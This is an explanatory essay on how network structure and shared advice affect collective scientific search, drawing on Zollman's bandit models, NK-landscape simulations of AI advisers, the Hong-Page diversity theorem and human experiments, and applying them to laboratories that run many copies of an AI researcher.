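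The reversal came partly from improvement in the complete network, whose members no longer dropped a method too quickly, and partly from worse results in the ring and the wheel. Many of the ring and wheel groups hadn't agreed on either method when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds, and Zollman counted this as failure. Some might have eventually agreed on the better method, although 10,000 rounds of experiments is already a very long time. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which either weak communication or strong priors can supply. Combining the two makes the diversity last too long.

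In these models, stubborn or badly informed researchers can form a better community. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on the models, points out that Zollman judges individuals by whether they choose what looks best given their current beliefs, but groups by whether they end up with the method that really is best. If researchers looked further ahead, they would sometimes try the method that seems worse, and much of the conflict between the individual and the group would go away.

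### How often the effect should occur

Zollman wrote that changing the payoffs changed how much his three networks differed but never their ranking. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model over a much wider range of settings and often found no measurable difference. In a group of ten with 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. They never saw the complete network do better.

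A rough calculation shows why small margins matter. In a round of 1,000 trials, a method that works 50.1% of the time yields on average one more success than a method that works half the time, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from one round. At 52.5%, the average gain is 25 successes, and ten researchers who pool their results will seldom all be misled.

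The ring's advantage also shrinks in larger groups, because they produce more evidence in every round. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's tiny margin, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network needed 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977, and few communities would wait that much longer to avoid a failure that happens in less than 1% of runs.

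The effect is therefore limited to hard problems, where groups are small, each round brings little data and the methods are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues don't claim that such problems are rare in science, but nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model, and this makes them less confident that the effect matters in practice. They also find it odd to recommend that researchers ignore data when data are scarce. They argue that it would be better to have researchers who keep investigating both theories, or to demand more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. The four researchers in the example gave up after 20 trials, whereas distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 600 by common statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

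Exploration can reverse the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight researchers usually choose the method with the best record so far but try the other one with a fixed probability. On average, the ring does better when this probability is low, and the complete network does better when it is high. Rosenstock and colleagues confirmed this with probabilities of 5% and 35%, and found that both differences shrank as the better method became easier to recognise. Exploration also prevents researchers from permanently abandoning the better method, as they can in Zollman's original model. If the four researchers in the example each had a 5% chance per round of trying the abandoned method, the chance that at least one of them tried it within ten rounds would be 87%.

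A sparse network is one of several ways to keep a method in use. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms known to help groups work by increasing transient diversity. Its examples include sparse networks, people's reluctance to change their behaviour, and errors in passing on information. In *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer (2019) question whether transient diversity is the decisive factor in efficient inquiry. They examine what produces diversity separately from how diversity relates to efficiency. Zollman's results make this separation necessary, because his sparse networks of stubborn researchers were very diverse but did badly.

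The model also makes the debatable assumption that each method has a fixed success rate. According to the lecture slides, a new technique often gets more useful as scientists learn to apply it, and less useful once they have used up the easy applications. If early trials are worse than later ones, even a large, honest set of early results will make a new method look bad. Committing to develop the method for some time might help.

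### What colleagues tell each other

Zollman's researchers exchange raw results. Real researchers also exchange conclusions, and other models of scientific communication have them do only that. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), compares three kinds of communication in one simulation. Ten agents try to work out whether a hypothesis is true, which it always is. In each of 100 rounds, every agent runs a test that gives the right answer with a fixed probability between 51% and 90%. The agents then do one of four things:

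- They pass on the result of the test.
- They average their own belief with the mean belief of their neighbours.
- They testify, by telling their neighbours whether they think the hypothesis is true.
- They don't communicate.

When the agents read their evidence correctly, sharing results was the most accurate, followed by averaging and then by no communication. Testimony was much worse than no communication and often led the whole group to agree on the wrong answer. In this simulation, an agent gives a colleague's opinion as much weight as a test. If a few early tests mislead some agents, they report their disbelief, their neighbours adopt it and report it back, and the repeated opinions soon outnumber the tests.

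Assaad also gave each agent a random bias, so that some overrated the evidence for the hypothesis and others underrated it. On hard problems, agents who shared results then did worse than agents who didn't communicate, because the more evidence a biased agent received, the further its beliefs moved from the truth. Averaging did best, because the opposing biases partly cancelled out.

These results don't contradict Zollman's. Assaad's agents receive a new test result every round whatever they believe, so abandoning a method doesn't stop them from learning about it. Assaad also reports averages over sparse and dense networks and leaves the effect of network structure to later work. The comparison does show that what agents share matters, as well as how many links they have. A board where copies post their data is quite different from one where they post verdicts such as "this approach is dead",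 particularly if other copies repeat the verdict. Averaging also can't cancel an error that all the copies share.

### From colleagues to copies

Copies that all read the same board form a complete network. In Zollman's simulations, however, researchers start on different methods because their priors differ, whereas copies may have nearly the same prior.

Suppose all four researchers in the example are copies with a Beta(2,3) prior. Each estimates the new method's success rate at 0.40, so none tries it. Removing links can't help, because there are no results to share. If they all have a Beta(3,2) prior instead, each estimates the rate at 0.60 and all four try the method. They then read the same 40 results and reach the same new estimate. If at least 20 trials succeed, they all continue. Otherwise they all stop, which happens about 21% of the time.

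Hiding results can still help copies that start out optimistic. If each of the four saw only its own ten trials, all four would stop after the first round in only about 0.5% of cases, because they would rarely all be unlucky. Different evidence can therefore partly substitute for different priors, but only once the copies have begun to test the method, which they never do if they all start with a low opinion of it.

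Shared stubbornness has the same weakness. Strong priors help Zollman's complete network because different researchers are stubborn about different methods. Ten copies that are all firmly convinced the old method is better will keep using it.

The remedy that Rosenstock and colleagues prefer, continued testing of both theories, is much easier to apply to copies than to people. Zollman assumes that researchers always choose what looks best now, partly because scientists are rewarded for current success and each would rather leave exploring to others. Neither reason applies to a copy instructed to test the new method 600 times whatever the early results. Sixty copies could finish those trials in one round of ten each. They could also share every result immediately, because early results would no longer decide whether the trials continue. Zollman's finding about strong priors also suggests that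 a laboratory that tells some copies to hold on to an unpopular approach should let them see all the results, so that they can eventually agree.

A large population of copies may be outside the range where the Zollman effect occurs. If the experiments are programs that need little compute, thousands of copies can produce plenty of data, and in the model the network then affects little except how quickly the copies converge. The effect is more plausible where each trial is a training run that needs a lot of compute and the methods differ only slightly, since the copies will have few results to learn from.

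More data helps only if the errors are independent. In all of Zollman's simulations, misleading results occur by chance, and enough repetition will correct them. The 1954 ulcer study was misleading because its stain didn't show the bacteria clearly, so repeating it with the same stain would probably have produced the same answer. Copies that share a faulty way of running or analysing an experiment could do 600 trials and be wrong in every one. Neither a sparse network nor an instruction to persist would correct this, but instructing one copy to use a different technique might.

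### An AI that sums up everyone's beliefs

Researchers may also learn about each other's views through a summary. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, adds an AI system to a network of people who influence each other. It builds on the DeGroot model, in which each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The paper measures how far this consensus is from the plain average of everyone's initial evidence, which is the best estimate the group could make.

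The AI "aggregator" learns from people's beliefs and passes a summary back to them. Its output follows the rule *a*(*t*+1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ)*m*(*t*), where *m* is a weighted average of current beliefs and ρ is between 0 and 1. The output stays close to that average when ρ is near 0 and changes slowly when ρ is near 1. People mix the output into their own beliefs, so the AI soon learns from opinions it helped form.

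The main theorem concerns a society with a majority group and a minority group whose members listen mostly to their own side. The designer chooses how much weight the AI gives to each group, but doesn't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. If the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, almost no choice of weights improves the consensus in every case the designer has to allow for, but if it updates more slowly, a range of weights does. The right weights can still help with a fast-updating AI when the designer knows the circumstances.

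An example that applies the paper's formula to invented numbers shows how the speed matters. The majority is twice as large as the minority, and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. When forming their beliefs, majority members give the AI 5% of the weight and minority members give it 90%. The AI gives every person's belief equal weight.

| Arrangement | Majority's share of influence on the consensus |
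|---|---|
| Plain average of the initial evidence | 67% |
| No AI | 78% |
| Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | 85% |
| Slow AI (ρ = 0.99) | 68% |

Without the AI, the majority already has too much influence. The fast AI makes this worse, even though it treats everyone equally. Minority members largely replace their own beliefs with its summary, so the beliefs it learns from next reflect less of their evidence. The slow AI does much better because it mostly preserves the fair average of what people believed before they began to influence each other.

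A population of copies would have an aggregator of this kind if one agent kept condensing the board into a summary that the others read before each step. The example suggests recording what each copy concluded before it read the summary. Identical copies have little initial variety to lose, so the record would matter most for copies with different instructions or experimental results. The comparison is loose because the people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model receive no evidence after the start and don't choose what to investigate, so a bad consensus can't cut off further experiments as it does in Zollman's model.

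Acemoglu and colleagues also find that separate aggregators for separate topics improve the consensus on every topic, and that replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one. The assumptions favour this result, because each group has evidence about only one topic and that topic's aggregator learns only from that group. Uninformed people also start with a belief of zero, which the model averages with other people's beliefs as if it were a real opinion. A laboratory could copy the design by giving each line of research its own summary, written only from the work of the agents who ran the experiments, but it would first need to know whose evidence bears on which question.

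## Simulations of search with shared results or a shared AI adviser

Zollman's simulated researchers settle on the wrong method because some of their results are misleading by chance. Even when every result is accurate, a community can settle too early if its members copy the best approach found so far and stop looking for others. Simulations of this problem mostly use the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin developed in 1987 to study evolution.

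In an NK landscape, a research strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no choices. A team developing a drug might have to choose whether to screen compounds by computer, whether to test them in mice and whether to recruit patients through local clinics. Each choice contributes something to the strategy's score, and the size of the contribution depends on that choice and on *K* others. The score is the average of the contributions:

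*f*(*d*) = (1/*N*) Σ φᵢ(*d*ᵢ; the *K* choices that affect choice *i*)

The simulation draws the contributions φᵢ at random. If *K* is 0, a researcher can settle each choice separately and will always reach the best strategy. As *K* rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, because changing one choice also changes what the others are worth. With 20 choices there are about a million strategies. If each choice depends on all 19 others, neighbouring strategies have unrelated scores, so each strategy has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all 20 of its neighbours, and the landscape has about 50,000 local optima on average.

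### When copying a better colleague backfires

A case with three choices, each of which depends on the other two, is small enough to list in full.

| Strategy | Score | Where the best single change leads |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | nowhere better |
| 100 | 0.5 | 000 |
| 010 | 0.5 | 011 |
| 001 | 0.5 | 011 |
| 110 | 0.4 | 111 |
| 101 | 0.4 | 111 |
| 011 | 0.7 | 111 |
| 111 | 1.0 | nowhere better |

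Suppose one researcher is at 000, which scores 0.6, and another is at 110, which scores 0.4. If the second copies the first, their score rises, but both are then stuck, because any single change from 000 lowers the score to 0.5. Both do better if the second researcher searches alone before either copies. By trying the three possible single changes from 110 and keeping the best, the second researcher reaches 111, which has a perfect score, and the first can then copy it.

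A researcher working alone can also miss 111. In many of these simulations, researchers accept the first improvement they happen to try, and a researcher at 110 who does this reaches 111 only half the time.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) studied this trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, whose model is the basis for most later work. Their simulated researchers can copy a more successful neighbour or experiment with their own strategy. They varied the network's average path length, the typical number of links between two members, and how often researchers look at each other's work. Short paths and frequent looking gave higher scores early on but lower scores in the long run, because researchers converged on a local optimum before anyone had explored much of the landscape.

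This resembles the Zollman effect, but the remedies differ. More careful experiments would help Zollman's researchers but not Lazer and Friedman's, who already know exactly how good each strategy is.

The effect of group size also differs. In Zollman's model, the advantage of a sparse network shrinks as the group grows. Fontanari and Rodrigues (2015), in *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*, had simulated agents imitate the most successful agent they could see. On smooth landscapes, dense and centralized networks helped. On rugged ones they helped only small groups, and large groups did better when information travelled slowly. This is probably because extra researchers on a landscape add starting points rather than evidence, and those starting points are wasted if everyone immediately copies one leader. A laboratory with thousands of copies of an AI researcher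 could therefore have enough data to avoid the Zollman effect and still be in the size range where fast imitation does the most damage.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) finds that groups whose members only copy each other often do worse than the same people working independently. Its model also lets members collaborate by combining different perspectives to find solutions that none of them could reach alone. Networks that spread information slowly do better when members mostly copy, and highly connected networks do better when members mostly collaborate. Copies of an AI can copy each other, but it is less clear how much they gain from collaborating, since their perspectives differ less.

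The evidence from people is also less clear-cut than Lazer and Friedman's result. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) cites an experiment by Mason and Watts that found no significant difference between networks in the chance of success.

### One adviser for a hundred research teams

The social scientists Messeri and Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to use a narrower range of methods while thinking they were exploring everything. In August 2026, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin built an NK model of this concern in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. They simulated 100 research teams with 20 choices each and ran every combination of settings 1,000 times.

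The teams start with random strategies. Each one has the expertise to explore only some of the choices without help: 5, 10 or 15 of the 20, depending on the community. In every round, a team does one of three things:

1. With a fixed probability, 10% in the main results, it copies the whole strategy of its best neighbour in a random network.
2. Otherwise, it may ask an AI adviser. The probability of asking is the community's "use rate", which ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%.
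3. If it does neither, it changes one randomly chosen choice within its expertise.

A team adopts a change only if its score improves, but a failed attempt still costs the round.

The adviser covers only ten of the twenty choices, which stand for computational matters such as data analysis. The other ten stand for matters such as the design of animal studies. When a team asks for advice, the adviser returns the ten computational choices of the team with the highest current score, regardless of the asking team's other ten choices.

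The three-choice case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the adviser covers the first two choices, the leading team is at 111 and another team is at 000. The adviser recommends 11, which works for the leading team because its third choice is 1. The other team's third choice is 0, so following the advice gives it 110. That scores 0.4, so the team rejects it and has wasted a round.

How often such mismatches occur depends on how cleanly the problem splits into its two halves. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this with a number they call modularity, the share of dependencies that stay within one half. They count each choice as depending on itself, so in the main results, where *K* is 9, each choice has ten dependencies. At a modularity of 1, all ten are in its own half, and a team can solve the two halves separately. At 0.6, an average of four are in the other half.

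When modularity was 0.8 or higher, the adviser reliably raised the community's final average score, particularly at low to moderate use rates. At 0.7 or lower, it made little difference at best, and it did harm at high use rates.

The adviser reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Diversity here is the number of choices on which a typical pair of teams differ, summed over all rounds. Nearly all the communities agreed on a single strategy by the end, with or without AI, so the measure reflects how soon their variety disappeared. Diversity fell most on highly modular problems, where scores rose. The losses were smaller on less modular problems, but scores there showed no lasting gain. Judging harm by diversity alone would therefore rank these problems in reverse order.

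Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways the adviser does harm. Teams copy an early leader and get stuck, which is a familiar problem, and they also waste time on unsuitable advice. At the highest use rate, a team spends only about 11% of its rounds exploring on its own, so there are fewer discoveries for anyone to copy.

In the first tenth of the rounds, the adviser produced substantial gains both for teams with narrow expertise, which could explore 5 choices, and for teams with broad expertise, which could explore 15. Once the communities had settled, those with narrow expertise kept a small benefit because the adviser had filled gaps they could not fill themselves, but in those with broad expertise the early gains often turned into losses. A laboratory that tested such a tool only briefly could easily miss these losses and conclude that it worked.

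Some features of the model favour the adviser. It always has correct information about which team is ahead, and the teams can tell at once whether its advice helps. Real researchers may adopt bad advice and discover the problem years later, most likely in areas where they lack expertise and want help. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could therefore be much greater in real research than in the simulation. On the other hand, a comparison over 1,000 runs can detect differences too small to matter in practice.

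### Random advice and personal advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two proposed remedies. A randomized adviser picks one of the ten best-performing teams at random and passes on that team's computational choices. A personalized adviser looks at the asking team's whole strategy and tells it which one computational choice to reverse to raise its score the most.

| Adviser | Problem splits poorly | Problem splits completely |
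|---|---|---|
| Same advice for everyone | negligible help to harm | helps, but less as use rises |
| Randomized | no help to harm | helps, even at high use |
| Personalized | substantial help | helps, slightly less than randomized |

Randomizing recommendations keeps teams from all adopting the same one, but a recommendation that ignores a team's other choices can still be wrong for that team. If the recommended half of a solution and the team's own half contribute independently to the result, this mismatch doesn't occur, and varying the good recommendations is enough.

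The personalized adviser avoided mismatches and, at low use rates, slightly increased diversity, because teams in different positions received different advice. But it looks only one step ahead. In the three-choice case, it would advise a team at 010 to make the best change among its first two choices, which leads to 000, a dead end. Changing the third choice instead would have taken the team to 011 and then 111.

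This weakness is more serious on fully modular problems than it might seem. With *K* at 9, each choice depends on all nine others in its half, so each half is as rugged as a ten-choice problem can be. By the same reasoning as before, each half has about 93 local optima. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better. Performance also improved when teams spent most of their exploration on the ten choices that the adviser didn't cover. Both results are consistent with the adviser leading teams to nearby optima on its half while they neglected the other half.

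The comparison between the remedies is somewhat unfair, however. The uniform and randomized advisers only have data on how well existing strategies have performed. The personalized adviser also has the true scores of strategies that nobody has tried, so it has far more information as well as a better way of using it. Fazelpour and colleagues partly address this with two further tests. In the first, a version of the personalized adviser that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same overall pattern. In the second, an adviser passed on an existing team's ten choices, as the uniform adviser does, but picked the set that best suited the team asking. It substantially outperformed the uniform adviser, which shows that suitability matters, but it too needed the true scores of combinations that no team had tried. An adviser that had to estimate those scores from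 past results might lose much of the advantage.

An earlier simulation, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to personalization. The personalized adviser controlled 4 of 20 choices, and each of the 20 depended on 5 others. It tried all 16 combinations of its four choices and recommended the best. When researchers used it in a quarter of the rounds in which they would otherwise have explored, their community did better than any other. When they used it in three-quarters of those rounds, they led at first and then fell behind a community with no AI. By the later rounds, a typical query to the adviser brought almost no improvement. This makes sense, because once the adviser has found the best setting of its four choices, it can't improve on that setting until one of the other sixteen changes, and researchers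 who keep asking rarely change them.

At high use rates, the best-performing community was one in which only half the researchers had the adviser. Those researchers made rapid early gains that spread through the network, while the others kept exploring after the adviser had no more improvements to suggest. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that frequent queries became helpful again on much more rugged landscapes, so the best use rate depends on the landscape.

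### From teams with a tool to copies on a board

Both simulations model human teams that do the research themselves and consult one AI tool. The teams start from different places and have different expertise. Two random starting strategies differ on about 10 of the 20 choices, so there is a lot of variety that the adviser can reduce. If the researchers were copies of one model, they might start with very little variety.

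In the three-choice case, if ten copies all start at 100 and accept only improvements, they all end at 000, the only improvement available, so ten copies do no better than one. If they all start at 110 and each tries changes in a random order, each has an even chance of reaching 111, so the chance that at least one gets there is 99.9%. Random sampling can therefore spread identical researchers over the available routes, but it can't help if their shared starting point has no route to the best strategy. Giving the copies different starting points would help in that case.

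A shared message board can also act as the uniform adviser. Suppose the copies are improving a training method, and one posts that a certain learning rate gave it the best score so far. If the others adopt that learning rate but keep their own data and architecture, they combine part of one strategy with the rest of another, which is how the team at 000 ended up with a worthless recommendation. In the model, adopting a complete strategy always reproduces its score, but adopting only part of it may not. Posting the full configuration would reduce mismatches, but it would also make it easier for all the copies to adopt the same strategy.

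Copies probably resemble the broadly skilled communities more than the narrow ones, since any copy can work on any part of a computational problem. Uniform advice did lasting harm most often in the broadly skilled communities. This comparison is an extrapolation, as neither paper simulated identical researchers. The result with half the community using the tool suggests that letting only some of the copies read the board's recommendations would be an easy precaution.

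### The argument for diverse teams of AI systems

Singer and Garzino Demo draw on this kind of research to argue more broadly that AI developers put too much effort into building one very capable system, and that diverse groups of AI agents are more likely to make major discoveries. They give three reasons: diverse groups consider more hypotheses, keep rival hypotheses going for longer, and allow some members to be cautious while others take risks, which is hard for any one researcher to do at once.

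Singer and Garzino Demo use the Wright brothers to illustrate the last point. Critics of language models have argued that a model trained on late nineteenth-century evidence would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that most human experts reached the same conclusion, and that aviation succeeded because the community had room for a few people who ignored that conclusion. They propose making similar room in AI research by separating groups of agents, so that a cautious manager can't stop a wild idea before anyone has developed it. They also warn that the "mixture of experts" design of many current models doesn't provide this diversity. Its experts are parts of one network, trained together toward a single objective, so they share blind spots.

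Their other historical examples include the discovery of DNA's structure and the development of COVID-19 vaccines. All the examples are successes, so they are weak evidence. A fair test would also count fields where rival approaches used up money and talent for decades after the right answer was fairly clear.

*Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (Lu Hong and Scott Page, 2004) first describes a simulation, though it relies more heavily on a mathematical result. In the simulation, a solver stands on a ring of 2,000 positions with random values. Each solver has its own set of three fixed distances and can jump forward by any of them if the jump leads to a higher value. Team members take turns, each continuing from where the last one got stuck. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than teams of the ten best individuals,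 because the best individuals tended to have similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

Their theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution and never move to a worse one.
- No solver can always find the best solution alone.
- Wherever a team might get stuck short of the best solution, some kind of solver in the pool can make an improvement.
- One kind of solver is better on average than every other kind.

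Under these conditions, a large enough team drawn at random from a large enough pool will almost surely beat an equally large team of the pool's best individuals.

The three-choice landscape gives a small version. Suppose there are three kinds of solver, and average their final scores over all eight starting points.

| Team | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Solvers who can change only the first choice | 0.65 |
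| Solvers who can change only the third choice | 0.70 |
| Solvers who can change only the second and third together | 0.65 |
| One of each kind | 1.00 |

The first three results are the same whether there is one solver or a hundred of the same kind. A team with one solver of each kind always reaches 111. Starting at 000, for example, the solver who changes two choices together moves the team to 011, and the solver who changes the first choice then moves it to 111. Even three solvers drawn at random, who may be of the same kind, average 0.83, compared with 0.70 for three of the best kind.

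The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem has almost no content once its assumptions are clear. In a large enough pool, every kind of solver appears many times, so the "best" team consists entirely of copies of one solver and gets stuck wherever that solver would get stuck alone. A large enough random team contains every kind, and by assumption some kind can always make an improvement, so the team can't get stuck. The small example works for the same reason, since without the solver who changes two choices together, the other two can't leave 000.

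Thompson also thought that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the simulation's result, but Singer disputed this in a 2019 paper. That same year, Singer, Patrick Grim and other colleagues found that the advantage of diverse teams depended on how random the landscape was. On the original ring, nearby positions have unrelated values, so a solver's skill is not expertise in any useful sense. Real fields have more structure, which people can learn.

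Thompson's criticism is very damaging to the theorem as a claim about human experts, who are never clones, but much less so as a claim about copies of an AI. A laboratory gets a team of clones when it runs its best model many times with the same instructions and no randomness. For such a team, the theorem makes the valid, if obvious, point that more copies add nothing if they all get stuck in the same place.

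The theorem offers less support for the positive half of Singer and Garzino Demo's argument. It assumes that the pool contains the skills the problem requires, and nobody can check this for an open research problem. Adding a different model helps only if that model has the missing skill. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement, which requires a perfect verifier. It doesn't compare a diverse team with a single much stronger system, which could be a better use of the same money.

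### Whether less variety can bring more novelty

In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that a loss of diversity may be a step toward more novelty. Ghafouri accepts that generative AI makes work more alike, because models favour probable outputs and people accept fluent answers without much checking, but argues that work in a standard form is easier to move between fields and that much innovation consists of combining existing ideas. In one example, AI tools lead drug researchers toward the same biological pathways but also give them a common way to describe molecules. A team working on Alzheimer's disease might then notice that its compound shares a component with a cancer drug, and combine the two lines of work.

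Novelty is predicted to follow a U-shaped curve, falling as AI spreads through a field and recovering after a delay as people start combining the standardized pieces.

This conflicts with the simulations less than it seems to. Fazelpour and colleagues also found that uniformity could accompany better results on problems that split cleanly into parts, and they point out that scientists often make a problem modular by agreeing on standards and protocols. If standard forms let projects use each other's components, those forms would move a field toward the conditions in which shared advice helps. However, the simulations have no equivalent of Ghafouri's recovery, because the landscape is fixed and a community that has agreed on a strategy keeps it.

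Ghafouri proposes a framework with testable predictions but offers no data or simulation. The framework would be false if novelty fell steadily and never recovered, or rose immediately with no initial dip. The delay before recovery varies by field and has no stated limit, so a defender could explain a long decline by saying the recovery hasn't started yet.

The framework also gives little reason to expect a recovery in a laboratory that runs copies without much supervision. Ghafouri predicts that novelty will recover only if people actively choose and combine what AI produces, and that under purely automated use it will decline and not recover. Ghafouri's reason is that human curators can spot promising connections that the model can't infer. This claim about what models can do may stop being true as they improve.

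## Experiments with people and records of human science

Simulated researchers copy each other according to fixed rules, but people may ignore a better answer, copy half of it, or try something strange out of boredom. Several research teams tested whether too much contact hurts real groups by giving people hard search problems and controlling who could see whose results. Better-connected groups did better in one large experiment, but groups with less contact found better solutions in three others.

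### A map on which good connections helped

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, each player chose a point on a map, received a score from a hidden landscape with several peaks, and saw the points and scores of three neighbours. Every player had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks, which differed only in the distances between players. The average distance ranged from 2.2 steps in the tightest network to 3.87 in the loosest.

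Groups in the tighter networks earned more, even though Mason and Watts had chosen the kind of landscape that was supposed to favour slow networks. This result contradicted Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

The evidence for the difference is only moderately strong. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of the games and found that a group's average score was 4.65 points lower for each extra step of average distance. If distance made no difference, a slope at least this steep would turn up about 1% of the time when each game counts as a separate observation, and about 8% of the time when each network counts once. The second figure is more relevant to a claim about networks, and it is based on only eight networks.

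The experiment also didn't test whether seeing fewer results helps, as it does in Zollman's models, because everyone saw three neighbours' results throughout. The score was an average over all 15 rounds, which rewards a group for finding a decent answer early. The networks did not differ significantly in their chance of success.

### Tasks on which good connections hurt

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. The students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 trials. In each trial, a student combined three ingredients and received a score. A few combinations unlocked a new, stronger ingredient. The new ingredients formed two equally good lines, A and B. After unlocking the third ingredient in either line, a student could get further only by combining it with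 the third ingredient of the other.

In half of the 24 groups, all six players saw each other's results after every trial. Derex and Boyd split each of the other groups into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, these players saw only their partner's results. After that, they took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

Of the 12 fully connected groups, six reached the third ingredient of line A, four reached that of line B, and none reached both. Of the 12 divided groups, 11 reached it in line A, eight in line B, and seven in both. All seven then combined the two lines. If the two arrangements were equally good, all seven successes would occur under the same arrangement only about once in 220 times.

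The fully connected groups got stuck because their members were good at learning from each other. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon joined whichever line had advanced first. A beginner's score on the other line then looked poor by comparison. These groups were ahead early on but produced their best remedy after 35 trials on average, when half the game remained.

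Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best remedies required both lines. The result therefore shows what can happen when progress depends on combining separate lines of work, but it can't show how often real research depends on such combinations.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) used a task closer to the work that AI research agents do. Its 180 participants, who had training in statistics, chose which variables to include in a predictive model. In one problem, they had to predict a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which allow 16,384 models. Each of the eight trials had two groups with the same problem and starting models. In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else and saw a leader board with the top four models. In the other, each person saw only the models of their four nearest neighbours. Most groups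 had ten members, and each trial lasted 15 rounds.

The sparse group found a better model than the fully connected group in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, there would be a 1 in 128 chance of either group winning all eight. On average, the best model in the sparse groups was 20% better than the best in the fully connected ones. Sparse groups found the best possible model in four trials, and fully connected groups never did.

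After the first round, though, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best one. Members of both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but the sparse groups found 36% more distinct models because their members explored from different places.

Brackbill and Centola designed their experiment so that participants would behave like Lazer and Friedman's simulated researchers. A participant who explored could add or remove variables only in small steps, and the software restored the old model if the new one was worse. The experiment is good evidence that fast sharing does harm under these rules, but weaker evidence about people who can accept a worse result for a while.

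### Taking breaks from each other

Contact within a group can also be intermittent. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied when people could see each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their routes.

| Players saw each other's routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality of routes |
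|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | higher |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | higher |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | lower |

Groups with intermittent contact were significantly better at finding the shortest route than groups with constant contact, after adjustment for the map and the players' ability. They were not significantly better at this than groups with no contact, but they had the advantage that their weaker players also ended up with good routes.

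Surprisingly, the leading players improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period apart, even though none of those routes was better than their own. The others' routes contained correct sections that the leader's route lacked, and they contained more of these when the others had been working alone. Players in constant contact were close to the shortest route in 18.5% of rounds but improved on their route in only 2.9% of those. Players in intermittent contact were close in 10.6% of rounds and improved in 8.9% of those.

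Bernstein and colleagues then ran more trials in which players could reload their own best route with one click. Players in the three arrangements found the shortest route in 39.1%, 39.3% and 38.1% of trials, so taking breaks no longer gave an advantage. With the reload option, players explored less while they were apart and had less to show each other afterwards.

This is a warning for anyone copying the design for AI agents, because agents would normally start from the best version so far, which a code repository keeps. Closing a shared message board for two hours out of three might achieve very little unless the agents also had to start some of their work from something other than that version.

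In Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*, one of the researchers calls the route-finding task "very stylized". Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from breaks from teamwork on simple problems, which need little exploration. They also expect no benefit on problems so rugged that similar solutions have unrelated scores, because part of someone else's solution would then be useless.

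### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What more contact meant | How far a player could move in one turn | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | shorter chains between players, with the same number of neighbours | anywhere on the map | more contact |
| Derex and Boyd | six people sharing results instead of two | only as far as the unlocked ingredients allowed | less contact, after a slower start |
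| Brackbill and Centola | links to everyone instead of four neighbours | a small change, or a copy of someone's model | less contact, after a slower start |
| Bernstein and colleagues | seeing others every round instead of every third | any new route | less contact, for finding the best route |

Part of the explanation is that the two tasks were difficult in different ways. Derex and Boyd point out that on Mason and Watts's map, a group stuck on a low peak could escape with a single lucky guess, because every point was open to every player. In the remedy task, a random jump was useless without the ingredients that came earlier in the line. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reported an older experiment in which groups searched for a number. The best network depended on how much exploration the problem required, and group members tended to converge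 on similar answers even when an equally good alternative existed.

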